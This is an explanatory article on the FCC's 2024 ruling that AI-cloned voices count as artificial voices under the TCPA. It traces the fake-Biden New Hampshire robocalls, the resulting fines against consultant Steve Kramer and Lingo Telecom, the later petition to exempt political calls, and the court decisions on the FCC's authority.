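# The US Federal Communications Commission and its 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices in robocalls

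## The fake Biden call and the law that already applied to it

On 8 February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main federal law on robocalls. A robocall is a call placed by an automatic dialing system, or one that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice. Eighteen days before the ruling, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in which President Joe Biden seemed to advise them to skip the state's primary election. Biden had not recorded the message. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it, and an acquaintance of his had produced it by voice cloning, the use of AI to generate speech that sounds like a particular person.

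The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC, which regulates interstate and international communications by radio, television, wire, satellite and cable, according to *Federal Communications Commission (FCC)*, a reference page from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The commission has five seats, and its members decide by vote. The president appoints commissioners, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the president picks one as chair. Under the statute, available on govinfo, no party can hold more than a bare majority of the full membership, or three seats. In early November 2026 only three commissioners were in office, two Republicans and a Democrat, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Senate Republicans Rush to Confirm Trump’s FCC Nominee*. Later that month, a Senate committee advanced a third Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs, Jacobson (2026) reported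 in *GOP Moves Thumann Severs FCC Pick Without Democrats*.

The FCC has authority over telephone companies, people who place calls, and radio and television stations, but not over AI developers as such. A company can build and sell voice-cloning software without the FCC's approval, and the agency's authority begins when somebody uses the resulting voice in a phone call or broadcast. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC in 2024, made the same distinction. She mentioned, with disapproval, AI-altered images of Donald Trump that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had circulated in 2023, but she thought the FCC had a role in the New Hampshire case because it involved a phone call.

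### The calls of 21 January 2024

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined Kramer, gives the most detailed account of the calls. The agency's investigators had subpoenaed his emails and those of the companies he used, and had interviewed him jointly with the New Hampshire attorney general's office, so the order includes timestamps or Kramer's own words for much of the story. By his own count, Kramer had worked on campaigns in 38 states and for 59 members of Congress.

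On Friday 19 January, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting Corp., a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to send a robocall to roughly 25,000 numbers on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to the acquaintance, who was Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine*. Carpenter used software on the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech generation, and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo, a payment app.

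Accounts differ on when Kramer first approached his associate. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), from a lawsuit that voters brought over the calls, puts it in November 2023. Kramer told investigators that he had asked only two or three days before the calls went out.

Kramer said he wrote the script himself. He included the phrase "What a bunch of malarkey" because he regarded "malarkey" as Biden's signature word and thought it would get people's attention. The rest of the message urged listeners to stay home. It said that Republicans had been trying to draw Democrats and independents into their primary, told listeners to "save your vote" for November, and said that voting on Tuesday would only help elect Trump. The message falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in the general election.

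Also on Saturday, Kramer emailed Voice Broadcasting the list of people to call. The file's name identified them as Democratic voters from February 2020, and Kramer later described them as registered Democrats who had voted before. He told the company to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, play the message both to people who picked up and to answering machines, and finish by 8:45.

On Sunday Kramer supplied the number that recipients would see on their screens. Sending false caller ID information is called spoofing, and it is illegal when the sender means to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Kramer wanted a number with a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he wanted it to belong to somebody connected with the campaign to write in Biden's name on the primary ballot. He searched the Federal Election Commission's records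 for the political committee behind that campaign and chose the number of its treasurer, Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. It was her personal cellphone number, and he used it without her knowledge.

Voice Broadcasting then proposed adding an opt-out message, and Kramer agreed. At the end of the recording, a different voice invited listeners to press two or call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. Kramer has maintained that the company did not know what he was doing, but the judge in the voters' lawsuit thought the proposal strongly implied that Voice Broadcasting knew what was in the message.

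Voice Broadcasting ran the calls on the equipment of Life Corp., a firm under the same ownership. Life Corp. sent several thousand of them to Lingo Telecom, a Texas carrier that acted as the originating provider, the first telephone company to put a call onto the public network. Lingo marked the calls with the highest level of confidence in their caller ID. In a news release that May, the FCC (2024) alleged that this marking was wrong and made other carriers less likely to detect the spoofing.

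Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls two days before the primary, finishing at 7:12 p.m., well ahead of schedule. The call count comes from Life Corp.'s answer to an FCC subpoena and is the best available. Kramer spoke of sending the message to 5,000 people, while the plaintiffs in the lawsuit attributed 13,235 calls to Lingo alone, a number the FCC did not verify.

Sullivan's phone started ringing at about 6:17. She shrugged off the first caller, a man asking about a political call from her number. By eight o'clock, while she was out at dinner, ten more calls had come in from numbers she did not recognise. She rang one back and reached a woman who said President Biden had phoned her and she wanted to come off the list. Sullivan went home, spent that evening and the next day trying to correct the story, and on Monday morning reported the calls to the state attorney general.

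Kramer kept quiet for five weeks. On 23 February, Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer, and three days later Kramer took public responsibility. He said he had wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI rather than influence the result (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges*, Associated Press). He also denied suppressing turnout, pointing out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. In a radio interview he compared himself to a tester who slips through airport security to expose its flaws. He had recently done ballot-access work for Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running against Biden, but Phillips disavowed the calls and Kramer said he had acted alone.

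Some evidence supports Kramer's claim that he meant the call as a warning. He told investigators that he had picked Sullivan partly for her media contacts, which makes sense if he wanted the call to get noticed. His behaviour afterwards is much harder to reconcile with that claim. On the Monday he texted Carpenter a link to a news story with the comment "shhhhhhh", and Carpenter later said that Kramer had assured him nobody could trace a spoofed call and had asked him to delete their emails. Someone staging a warning would presumably want to make it public. But his motive matters less than it seems to, because such a demonstration works only if it fools the people who hear it. Kramer could sincerely have wanted new rules and still have intended to deceive several thousand voters.

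### Two statutes on one phone call

The calls fell under two older federal laws, both in the U.S. Code section titled *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. The two laws are easy to confuse, and the rest of this account depends on distinguishing them.

The TCPA, passed in 1991, requires callers to get a person's prior express consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in a call to their cellphone or home landline, except in emergencies. On cellphones, the consent requirement also covers calls from automatic dialing systems, whatever the voice. Consent is required even if the message is true.

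Congress let the FCC exempt some kinds of calls to landlines, including calls with no commercial purpose. Political campaigns may therefore play recorded messages to landlines without getting consent first, but not to cellphones. The landline messages must identify the caller at the start and offer an automated way to opt out, by voice or by pressing a key, that adds the person's number to the caller's do-not-call list.

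The three voters who sued had all received the fake Biden call on landlines, and Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. argued that the call needed no consent because it was political. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire declined to decide whether the consent exemption covered such a call, because the message plainly failed the FCC's opt-out requirements anyway. The only opt-out the court could find in the message sent people to Sullivan's private phone.

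The FCC can fine callers who violate the TCPA. A state attorney general who sees a pattern of illegal calls to the state's residents can sue in federal court for an order to stop them and for $500 per violation. People who received the calls can also sue, for their actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater. In both kinds of lawsuit, the judge may triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly, so awards usually range from $500 to $1,500 a call. If every one of the 9,581 calls had led to a successful claim, the total would have been between $4.8 million and $14.4 million.

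In practice, three voters won judgments. Kramer never answered the lawsuit, so the magistrate judge took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed $7,500 for each voter, made up of a tripled TCPA award of $1,500 and $6,000 under two New Hampshire election laws. The district judge accepted the recommendation, The Center Square reported. Kramer had not dialed the numbers himself, but the magistrate judge held him responsible for the actions of Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. because they had acted as his agents.

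The other law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010, prohibits knowingly causing a caller ID service to transmit misleading or inaccurate information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain anything of value. It applies whatever voice the call uses and whether or not the recipient consented to it. Spoofing without such intent is legal, as when a doctor calls from home and displays the clinic's number. The FCC and the states can enforce the law, and a willful violation can also bring a criminal fine, but unlike the TCPA, it does not let the called person sue.

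A campaign that plays a cloned voice to cellphones without consent, but displays its own real number, violates the TCPA but not the Truth in Caller ID Act. A swindler who talks to victims live while displaying their bank's number violates the caller ID law but not the TCPA, at least if he dials by hand. Kramer's calls raised both problems, but the FCC fined him under the caller ID law alone and treated the cloned voice as further evidence of his intent.

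The TCPA already applied to the fake Biden calls on the night they went out, before any ruling on AI. Most discussion of the case concerns the word "artificial", which the FCC interpreted in its February ruling, but the statute covers "artificial or prerecorded" voices, and these calls were prerecorded. Carpenter made an audio file on Saturday morning, and Voice Broadcasting played it on Sunday evening with an opt-out line added. The message would still have been prerecorded if Kramer had hired a human impressionist instead of Carpenter, a magician who used ElevenLabs. The FCC itself described the message as prerecorded when it fined Kramer. When Voice Broadcasting and Life Corp. asked the court to throw out the TCPA claim, they argued that they had not initiated the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. The court's account of their case contains no argument that a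 cloned voice fell outside the statute, although they had every incentive to make one.

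## How the February 2024 ruling treats AI voices

The FCC had largely made up its mind about AI voices before anyone in New Hampshire received the fake Biden calls. On 16 November 2023 it opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls, a procedure for gathering comments without proposing a rule. In the notice, the commission wrote that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA's restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices. On 16 January 2024, five days before Kramer's calls went out, 26 state attorneys general urged the FCC to treat any AI technology that generates a human voice as an "artificial voice". USTelecom, a trade association for telephone companies, wanted similar explicit guidance, and no commenter argued the opposite.

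The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) is a declaratory ruling, an order in which an agency interprets existing law without adopting a new rule. The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 2 February, and it took effect on release on 8 February. The legal theory predated the New Hampshire calls, though the calls may well have hurried the vote. Commissioner Geoffrey Starks described them in his supporting statement.

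The TCPA restricts artificial voices without banning them, and a declaratory ruling can't outlaw anything the statute didn't already restrict. A caller who has consent may therefore use an AI voice. In the ruling, the commissioners accepted that some AI-generated calls neither deceive nor annoy people, and left consumers to choose whether to receive them. The headline of the FCC's (2024) news release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", is therefore misleading. In the Associated Press story *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, Swenson (2026) still described the FCC as having outlawed robocalls made with voice-cloning tools.

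The ruling put AI voices under the rules that already governed recorded ones. The caller needs prior express consent, unless the call is an emergency or an exemption applies. The message must begin by naming whoever is responsible for it and must include a phone number for them. A telemarketing message must also include a way to opt out. These rules do not require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI-generated, though the FCC later proposed such a requirement.

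### Why a generated voice is "artificial"

Congress didn't define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice" in the TCPA. The FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". Because this test depends on where the sound comes from, it treats a clone of the president's voice the same as a synthetic voice that imitates nobody, however lifelike they are. The FCC added that a call also uses a "prerecorded voice" when an AI system plays recorded material.

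The word "artificial" matters most for calls that nobody recorded in advance. Kramer's message was an audio file, so it was prerecorded under any interpretation. A conversational AI agent generates each reply during the call, in response to what the other person says. Before the ruling, a company could have argued that its agent played no recording and wasn't the kind of artificial voice Congress had in mind in 1991, because it answered questions as a salesperson would. The FCC ruled out that argument by stating that the TCPA has no exception for technology that purports to be equivalent to a live agent.

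Businesses had already tried something similar with soundboard software, which lets an operator listen to a call and reply by clicking on recorded clips. NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies petitioned the FCC about such calls, and in 2020 the FCC decided that the calls needed consent because they used a recorded voice, even though a live operator chose the clips. The 2024 ruling applies the same reasoning to AI. A person who supervises an AI agent or picks its next line isn't the one speaking.

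The FCC limited its conclusion to "current AI technologies" and never defined AI. The word "current" probably matters little for future speech generators, because the FCC's reason, that no person is speaking, would still hold. There is more room for argument about tools that alter a human voice during a call, such as software that softens an accent or translates a speaker's words while keeping the sound of their voice, neither of which the FCC discussed in the ruling.

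It is also unclear whether the ruling applies to text messages. Its conclusions concern voices on calls, and an ordinary text message has no voice, but the proceeding's title mentions "robotexts" and Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, described the decision as covering them. The ruling does not cover AI used without a generated voice, for example to write a script for a human to read out.

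### Four calls under the rules

If a home-security company's AI agent calls people to sell them alarms, the voice is artificial and the call is telemarketing, so FCC rules require written consent. The agent must also identify the company at the start of the call and offer an opt-out. These duties don't apply when the same agent answers a customer's call, because the ruling concerns outbound calls.

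It is less clear whether the consent rule applies if a human salesperson dials, talks for a minute and then hands the call to the AI agent. The FCC wrote about calls "initiated using" an artificial voice, so the company could argue that a human initiated this one. But the cellphone provision of the TCPA covers making any call "using" such a voice, and the company plainly uses one. The soundboard decision also suggests that the FCC would not readily accept a human presence that serves mainly to avoid the consent rule.

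A campaign might clone its candidate's voice, with her permission, to send a truthful reminder to vote to thousands of cellphones. It would need consent from every person it calls, although oral consent is enough because the reminder isn't telemarketing. The FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* confirms that political calls get no special treatment on cellphones. The candidate's permission makes no difference because the TCPA protects the person called, not the person whose voice is cloned. A campaign that cloned her opponent's voice would need the same consent. Other laws address whether the imitation is deceptive.

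If the campaign sends the identical message to landlines, the exemption for noncommercial calls lets it make up to three calls to each line in any 30-day period before it needs consent. Within that limit, the campaign may lawfully call a voter's landline without her consent but not her mobile phone, as was already the case before the ruling.

A person who speaks live through software is much harder to classify. One canvasser might talk into a microphone while a voice changer disguises him, and another, who has lost her speech to illness, might type sentences for a device to read aloud. The FCC's test doesn't seem to restrict the first canvasser's call, because a person is speaking. But software produces part or all of what the voter hears. If the voice changer makes the first canvasser sound like Joe Biden, the FCC could cite its statement that the TCPA covers technology that makes a real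 person appear to be speaking on the call. That passage concerns voices built from audio clips, though, and the FCC doesn't seem to have considered live speakers.

A literal reading of the ruling is less favorable to the second canvasser, because nobody is speaking aloud at her end and her position looks much like the soundboard operator's. The best argument for treating her differently is sensible but isn't in the ruling. She composes every word herself and the device stands in for her own speech, while the operator plays somebody else's.

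In September 2024, the FCC (2024) published proposed rules that included protection from TCPA liability for AI that helps people with disabilities use the phone. The proposal is not binding, but it suggests that the agency saw some risk of liability under existing law. The risk is small for everyday calls because the FCC has long treated giving someone your number as permission to call it. It is greater for a speech-aid user who calls strangers' cellphones, such as a canvasser.

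### How much a court must defer to the ruling

Until 2025, many trial courts would have treated the FCC's reading as binding because of the Hobbs Act, a federal law that requires direct challenges to FCC orders to be filed in the courts of appeals within 60 days. If nobody filed a challenge in time, district judges in later lawsuits often concluded that they had to apply the order, even if they thought it was wrong.

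The Supreme Court ended that practice in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp.* in June 2025. A clinic had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, under the TCPA for sending unsolicited faxes. During the lawsuit, the FCC decided that the statute's fax provision didn't cover faxes received through an online service. The district court considered itself bound by that decision, which badly weakened the clinic's class action. The justices held, six to three, that a district court hearing an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself. It should give the agency's interpretation appropriate respect, but it may disagree.

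The 2024 ruling therefore no longer settles whether an AI voice is "artificial" when a voter or a state attorney general sues in federal district court. A defendant can argue that the FCC misread the word. That argument would probably fail for a fully synthetic voice, because the FCC's reading is close to the word's ordinary meaning and has some judicial support. In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described an artificial voice as including a human-sounding voice originated by AI. The remark wasn't necessary to the outcome, because the case was about text messages, but it shows that a court can easily reach the FCC's answer without deferring to it. A live speaker using a voice changer would have a much better chance of persuading a judge to disagree with the FCC, whatever its view.

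The requirement for written telemarketing consent is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The statute requires only "prior express consent", and the FCC added the writing requirement by rule. In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down a different FCC rule, which would have made consumers consent to one seller at a time, holding that the agency can't require more than the ordinary meaning of those words. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied similar reasoning to the writing requirement itself in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*. The case concerned prerecorded calls to a customer who had given the company his cellphone number, and the court held that oral consent can be enough even for telemarketing. That decision would help an alarm company with an AI sales agent in a private suit in Houston, but relying on it nationally would be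 unwise because other circuits don't have to follow it.

The FCC has also been loosening the rules on withdrawing consent. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the FCC's meeting of 30 September 2026, would let callers designate an exclusive way to opt out. It would also let them apply a request to stop one category of informational robocalls only to that category.

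### The request to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to cellphones without prior consent. The petition explicitly covers AI-generated voices, and the relief would apply to callers of any party. Four days later, the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) invited responses and noted that the group was asking for both a waiver of an FCC rule and an exemption from the statute.

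An agency can waive its own rules but not an act of Congress, so the FCC needs statutory authority to exempt calls from the TCPA's consent requirement. The TCPA gives it that authority for calls to cellphones if the person called isn't charged for them, and lets it set any conditions it considers necessary for privacy. An exemption must also specify who may call, whom they may call and how often. If the FCC used this power, *McLaughlin* would be of limited help to opponents, because the agency would be exercising authority that Congress gave it, not just interpreting a word.

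Club for Growth took the conditions in its petition from the landline rules. According to The Dispute Index's summary of the dispute, *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition would allow each caller three calls to a number in any 30-day period and require an automated opt-out and a do-not-call list. The group also accepted that the calls must be free to the recipient. That condition may be hard to meet, because under the existing cellphone exemptions a call must not count against the limits of the recipient's phone plan, and a campaign dialing strangers has no easy way of knowing who has a limited plan.

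The group mainly argues that the rules for campaign calls should not depend on which kind of phone a voter uses. Noncommercial callers have been able to play recorded messages to landlines without consent since 1992. The group also argues that the present rules chill political speech, and that AI calls would help campaigns speak to voters in more languages and improve polling. David McIntosh, the group's president, compared campaign messages with the notices people already get about deliveries, bank accounts and medical appointments.

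The comparison with deliveries and banks is weak because those exemptions cover calls to people already in a transaction with the caller. The FCC limited the bank exemption to four purposes, such as warning of fraud or arranging the receipt of a money transfer, and to numbers the customer had provided (a condition it now wants to relax). A political robocall usually comes from an organisation the voter has never dealt with. The landline comparison is stronger because those calls also go to strangers, but tightening the landline rule would also remove the inconsistency.

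Club for Growth has also said that the calls it has in mind are not robocalls. Under the definition the FCC used in 2024, any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice is a robocall.

Opponents mostly attacked the conditions and the timing. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, argued that the three-call cap applies to each caller separately, and an election involves many campaigns, committees and non-profits. If twenty of them used their full allowance, a voter could receive sixty calls in a month. The center also objected that callers would have ten days to act on an opt-out, so a voter who opted out on 25 October could still hear from the same group on election day, 3 November. This objection is less serious because the cap would also apply during those ten days.

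Anna Gomez, who had voted for the 2024 ruling and was the only Democrat on the commission by 2026, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the FCC to reject the petition outright. It argued that unwanted political calls to cellphones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls, and that nobody has a workable definition of a "political" call. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, was more worried about conversational agents, which could make false promises on a candidate's behalf or mislead voters with incomplete answers.

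Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that campaigns could imitate an opponent's voice, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026). Even with the exemption, such calls wouldn't always be lawful, because callers would still have to identify themselves and obey the laws against harmful spoofing and voter intimidation. But Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Swenson that the change could weaken a major deterrent. His concern is reasonable, because someone who receives a cloned-voice call on a cellphone can now win a TCPA claim by showing that they never consented. They don't have to prove that the caller lied or meant any harm, which is usually much harder.

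The TCPA's robocall restrictions also raise a constitutional issue. Congress had added an exception for calls collecting debts owed to the government, which let debt collectors robocall cellphones without consent. Political consultants, who had no such exception, challenged this in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Six Supreme Court justices agreed that the exception violated the First Amendment, and the lead opinion reasoned that it made the legality of a call depend on its subject. The Court struck down the exception rather than extending it to political calls, which left the consent requirement in place for everyone.

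An exemption for political calls would seem to have the same defect. A campaign could use an AI voice to ask for votes, while a food bank that used one to ask for volunteers would be breaking the law. The especially strong protection for political speech probably wouldn't save the exemption. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court struck down a local code that allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service. The landline exemption largely avoids the problem because it covers all noncommercial calls, and commercial speech has weaker protection. The FCC could copy that approach for cellphones, but it would then have to allow AI calls from all charities, pollsters and advocacy groups.

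Club for Growth could use *Barr* against the FCC and argue that the agency already discriminates by favouring calls about parcels and bank accounts. This may be its best legal argument. But a court that accepted it might follow the Supreme Court's approach in 2020 and strike down the exemptions for parcels and banks, which would leave political callers where they are now.

The comment period closed on 19 October. EconoTimes reported that an FCC spokesperson had told Al Jazeera that asking for comments was routine and that the agency had no plans to move towards an order. The consent requirement was still in force during the midterm elections, and as of early December 2026 the FCC had announced no decision on the petition.

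## The penalties against the consultant and the carrier

Investigators learned Kramer's name sixteen days before Carpenter made it public by speaking to NBC News. The telephone industry's Industry Traceback Group traces suspicious calls by asking each company that carried them where they came from. By 31 January 2024, ten days after the fake Biden calls, the group had identified Lingo Telecom as the originating provider for some of them, according to the FCC. Lingo named Life Corp. as its customer, and on 7 February Life Corp. told the agency that Voice Broadcasting had placed the calls for Kramer.

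On 6 February the FCC's Enforcement Bureau sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop originating illegal robocalls. The same day, the bureau told all American phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic, without breaking the Communications Act or FCC rules, if Lingo did not deal with the problem within 48 hours. That threat was arguably more serious than any fine, because a carrier has little to sell if other companies won't accept its calls. The FCC could also make the threat without first proving a violation. Lingo replied the next day.

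On 23 May, the FCC voted on two notices of apparent liability, which proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo. In such a notice, the agency alleges a violation and proposes a fine that it may later reduce but not increase. According to the FCC, all five commissioners approved the notice against Kramer. The two Republicans, Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, concurred in the Lingo notice with evident reluctance.

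### Why Kramer's fine rests on the caller ID

Kramer confirmed by email that he had received the notice, but he never answered the allegations. On 30 September 2024 the FCC issued a forfeiture order for the full $6 million. It found only a violation of the Truth in Caller ID Act, so the fine does not depend on the FCC's AI ruling.

The FCC had to show that Kramer knowingly caused false or misleading caller ID to appear, and that he did so with wrongful intent. The first element was easy to show because Kramer had looked up Sullivan's number himself and told Voice Broadcasting to display it, and the FCC's rule covers people who cause spoofing indirectly.

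Either an intent to defraud or an intent to cause harm would have been enough, and the FCC found both. It based its definition of fraud on the common law: a false statement about an important fact, made by someone who knows it is false and wants to deceive. An ordinary fraud claim also requires a victim who relied on the lie, but the FCC dropped that element because the caller ID law punishes the intent, whether or not the scheme works. It therefore didn't need to find a voter who had stayed at home, which could have been difficult. The three voters who later sued had all realised that the caller wasn't Biden, and they all voted.

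The agency identified three falsehoods in the calls: that Biden had recorded the message, that people had to "save" their vote for November, and that calling Sullivan would get them off the call list. The intended harm was to both the voters and Sullivan, since the FCC has long treated unwanted callbacks as harm to the person whose number is spoofed. Kramer knew to expect callbacks, and told investigators that he normally asked campaigns for a line that wouldn't get tied up, "because you are going to get a response".

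The cloned voice was evidence of intent, though not an element of the violation. Kramer's request for Biden's voice and his use of the word "malarkey" helped show that he wanted listeners to believe the president was speaking. He had also told investigators that using a known politician's AI-generated voice brought a "tremendous jump" in responses to polls. The FCC also cited his misuse of AI as a reason for a larger penalty. But if he had used a human impressionist to read the same script, that would have been much the same evidence of deceit.

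The FCC had used the TCPA against an earlier set of election calls. In 2020, tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could expose them to arrest and debt collection. The FCC fined Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, the two conservative hoaxers responsible, about $5.1 million for violating the TCPA, Swenson reported. Kramer's fine was similar in size, but the FCC charged him with spoofing, which avoided an argument about whether political calls to landlines needed consent.

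The FCC based Kramer's fine on $1,000 per spoofed call, its usual rate in mass-spoofing cases. It doubled that rate because his conduct was intentional, egregious and substantially harmful. Staff had checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each displayed Sullivan's number, and $2,000 for each of those calls comes to $6 million. A fine for all 9,581 calls at that rate would have been about $19.2 million. At the legal maximum of $14,067 per call, the fine for the verified calls alone would have been $42.2 million.

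The FCC said it based the fine on a sample of the calls because checking every call can take a long time and fining some of them is enough to punish and deter. The first reason isn't very convincing here, because Life Corp. had already confirmed that all 9,581 calls carried the same false number. It seems more likely that the agency considered $6 million about the right amount.

Simington, who had approved the proposed fine in May, dissented from the final order. He attached no statement to it, though Rosenworcel and Gomez did. He may have dissented because of a Supreme Court decision issued between the two votes, *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from imposing penalties for securities fraud through in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. The FCC also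 fined Kramer without a jury.

### What Lingo vouched for

Lingo's alleged offence was signing the calls wrongly. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the originating provider attaches a digital signature to each internet-based call, along with a statement of what it knows about the caller's right to use the displayed number. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can weigh the statement with other information when deciding whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious. FCC rules have required most phone companies to use the system on their internet-based networks since June 2021.

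The originating provider chooses one of three levels of confidence, or attestation, which the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) takes from the industry's technical standard:

| Level | Does the provider know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No | No |

None of the attestation levels concerns what the caller says. If a campaign plays a cloned voice but displays its own number, its provider can correctly give the call an A-level attestation.

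Lingo gave 3,978 of the fake Biden calls an A-level attestation. It knew Life Corp., a customer for 16 years, but neither Life Corp. nor anyone else involved in the calls had the right to use Sullivan's number. A B-level attestation therefore appears to have been the accurate one.

On 20 February, Lingo wrote to the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life Corp.'s calls with an A. Five weeks later, it said the marking was company policy. Under that policy, Lingo gave an A to calls displaying another carrier's number if the customer certified that it would identify its own clients and had verified their link to the numbers they used. Life Corp. had certified this in July 2021 on a one-page checkbox form. Lingo also relied on its past research into Life Corp. and that customer's long calling history, but it did not separately check Sullivan's number.

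The FCC held that Lingo couldn't use a blanket form from 2021 to verify a number that Kramer picked in 2024, and that Lingo had left verification entirely to its customer without checking that the customer was doing it. The technical standard gave Lingo some support, since it mentions a "business agreement" as one way for a provider to confirm that a customer may use a number. Simington wrote in a statement published by the FCC that Lingo's defence "isn't an unreasonable one, because the FCC has never required a higher standard". According to CyberScoop, he believed that Lingo had probably complied with industry standards, and he urged the agency to write formal rules. Carr, who now chairs the FCC, warned against "rulemaking through enforcement".

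The FCC had the better reading of the standard. A provider that gives a call an A-level attestation must itself have "established a verified association" with the number, and a customer's general promise about all its future calls doesn't verify any particular number. The body that governs STIR/SHAKEN also lists A-level attestations on illegally spoofed calls as improper. But Simington and Carr had a fair complaint about notice. The FCC had not specified how much checking was enough, and a company should be able to learn that from a rule before it faces a $2 million fine.

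The FCC had no established penalty for a wrong attestation, so it applied the $1,000-per-call rate from its spoofing cases to 2,000 verified calls, with no increase for the seriousness of the violation. Lingo reported a higher figure of 13,235 calls eight days before the vote, but the FCC left it out of the calculation because staff had no time to check it.

Lingo settled on 21 August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed amount, payable in four instalments over a year. In the consent decree, Lingo admitted the facts about how it signed the calls but did not admit that it broke a rule. A copy of the decree is on file with the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire.

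Under the decree, Lingo may give an A only to calls displaying a number that Lingo itself assigned to the caller. This is stricter than the industry standard, which lets a provider vouch for another carrier's number if it has grounds to. Lingo must also collect and document the identity, address and line of business of any company that buys the type of connection Life Corp. used, and confirm that no court or regulator has found the company in breach of robocall law. Before relaying calls from another provider, Lingo must make similar checks on that provider and confirm that the provider has answered the industry's traceback requests for the past year. Lingo can't accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

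The restriction on A-level signatures is the duty that would have made a difference in January 2024. A customer of 16 years might well have passed the identity checks, but Lingo could not have given an A-level signature to calls displaying Sullivan's number. The calls might still have gone through with a B-level one, since a lower level only makes blocking more likely. The main compliance duties last until August 2027, and the FCC can add a year for each breach. The duties bind only Lingo, so the decree did not create the general rule for carriers that Simington had asked for.

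### Whether Kramer has to pay

AT&T and Verizon paid FCC fines of roughly $57 million and $47 million over their handling of customers' location data, then argued that the agency had violated their right to a jury trial. On 4 June 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure by eight votes to one in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc.*, reasoning that the agency's forfeiture orders don't oblige anyone to pay.

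The Court pointed out that the FCC can't collect a fine itself, that no interest builds up, and that the agency can't hold an unpaid order against the recipient in its other proceedings. If the recipient refuses to pay, the Justice Department may choose to sue within five years of the order. It must then prove its case as though the FCC had never found any facts, to a jury if the defendant wants one. The SEC's penalties in *Jarkesy* were different because that agency could take the money from a person's wages or tax refund. Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with the majority about juries but would have returned the carriers' money because they had paid believing they had to.

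The decision applies to Kramer because the FCC used the same procedure to fine him. He has no legal duty to pay the $6 million unless the Justice Department sues and wins, and it has until about 30 September 2029 to file. As of November 2025, he had refused to pay, according to the Associated Press story *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Neither that story nor Swenson's October 2026 article mentions a collection suit.

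The department would have strong evidence, including a recorded interview in which Kramer described choosing the number, and it would not need to meet the criminal standard of proof. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the department has to weigh its resources and priorities before suing. The service also expects that more people may now refuse to pay and wait to see whether they are sued. Kramer risks less by doing so than a phone company, which has to deal with the FCC year after year.

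The FCC has a firmer claim to Lingo's $1 million than to Kramer's $6 million, because Lingo signed a settlement. The money became a debt to the government as soon as the decree was signed, and a missed instalment would have made the whole balance immediately due, with interest. Lingo also gave up any right to a fresh trial if the government had to enforce the agreement.

### The acquittal and the voters' lawsuit

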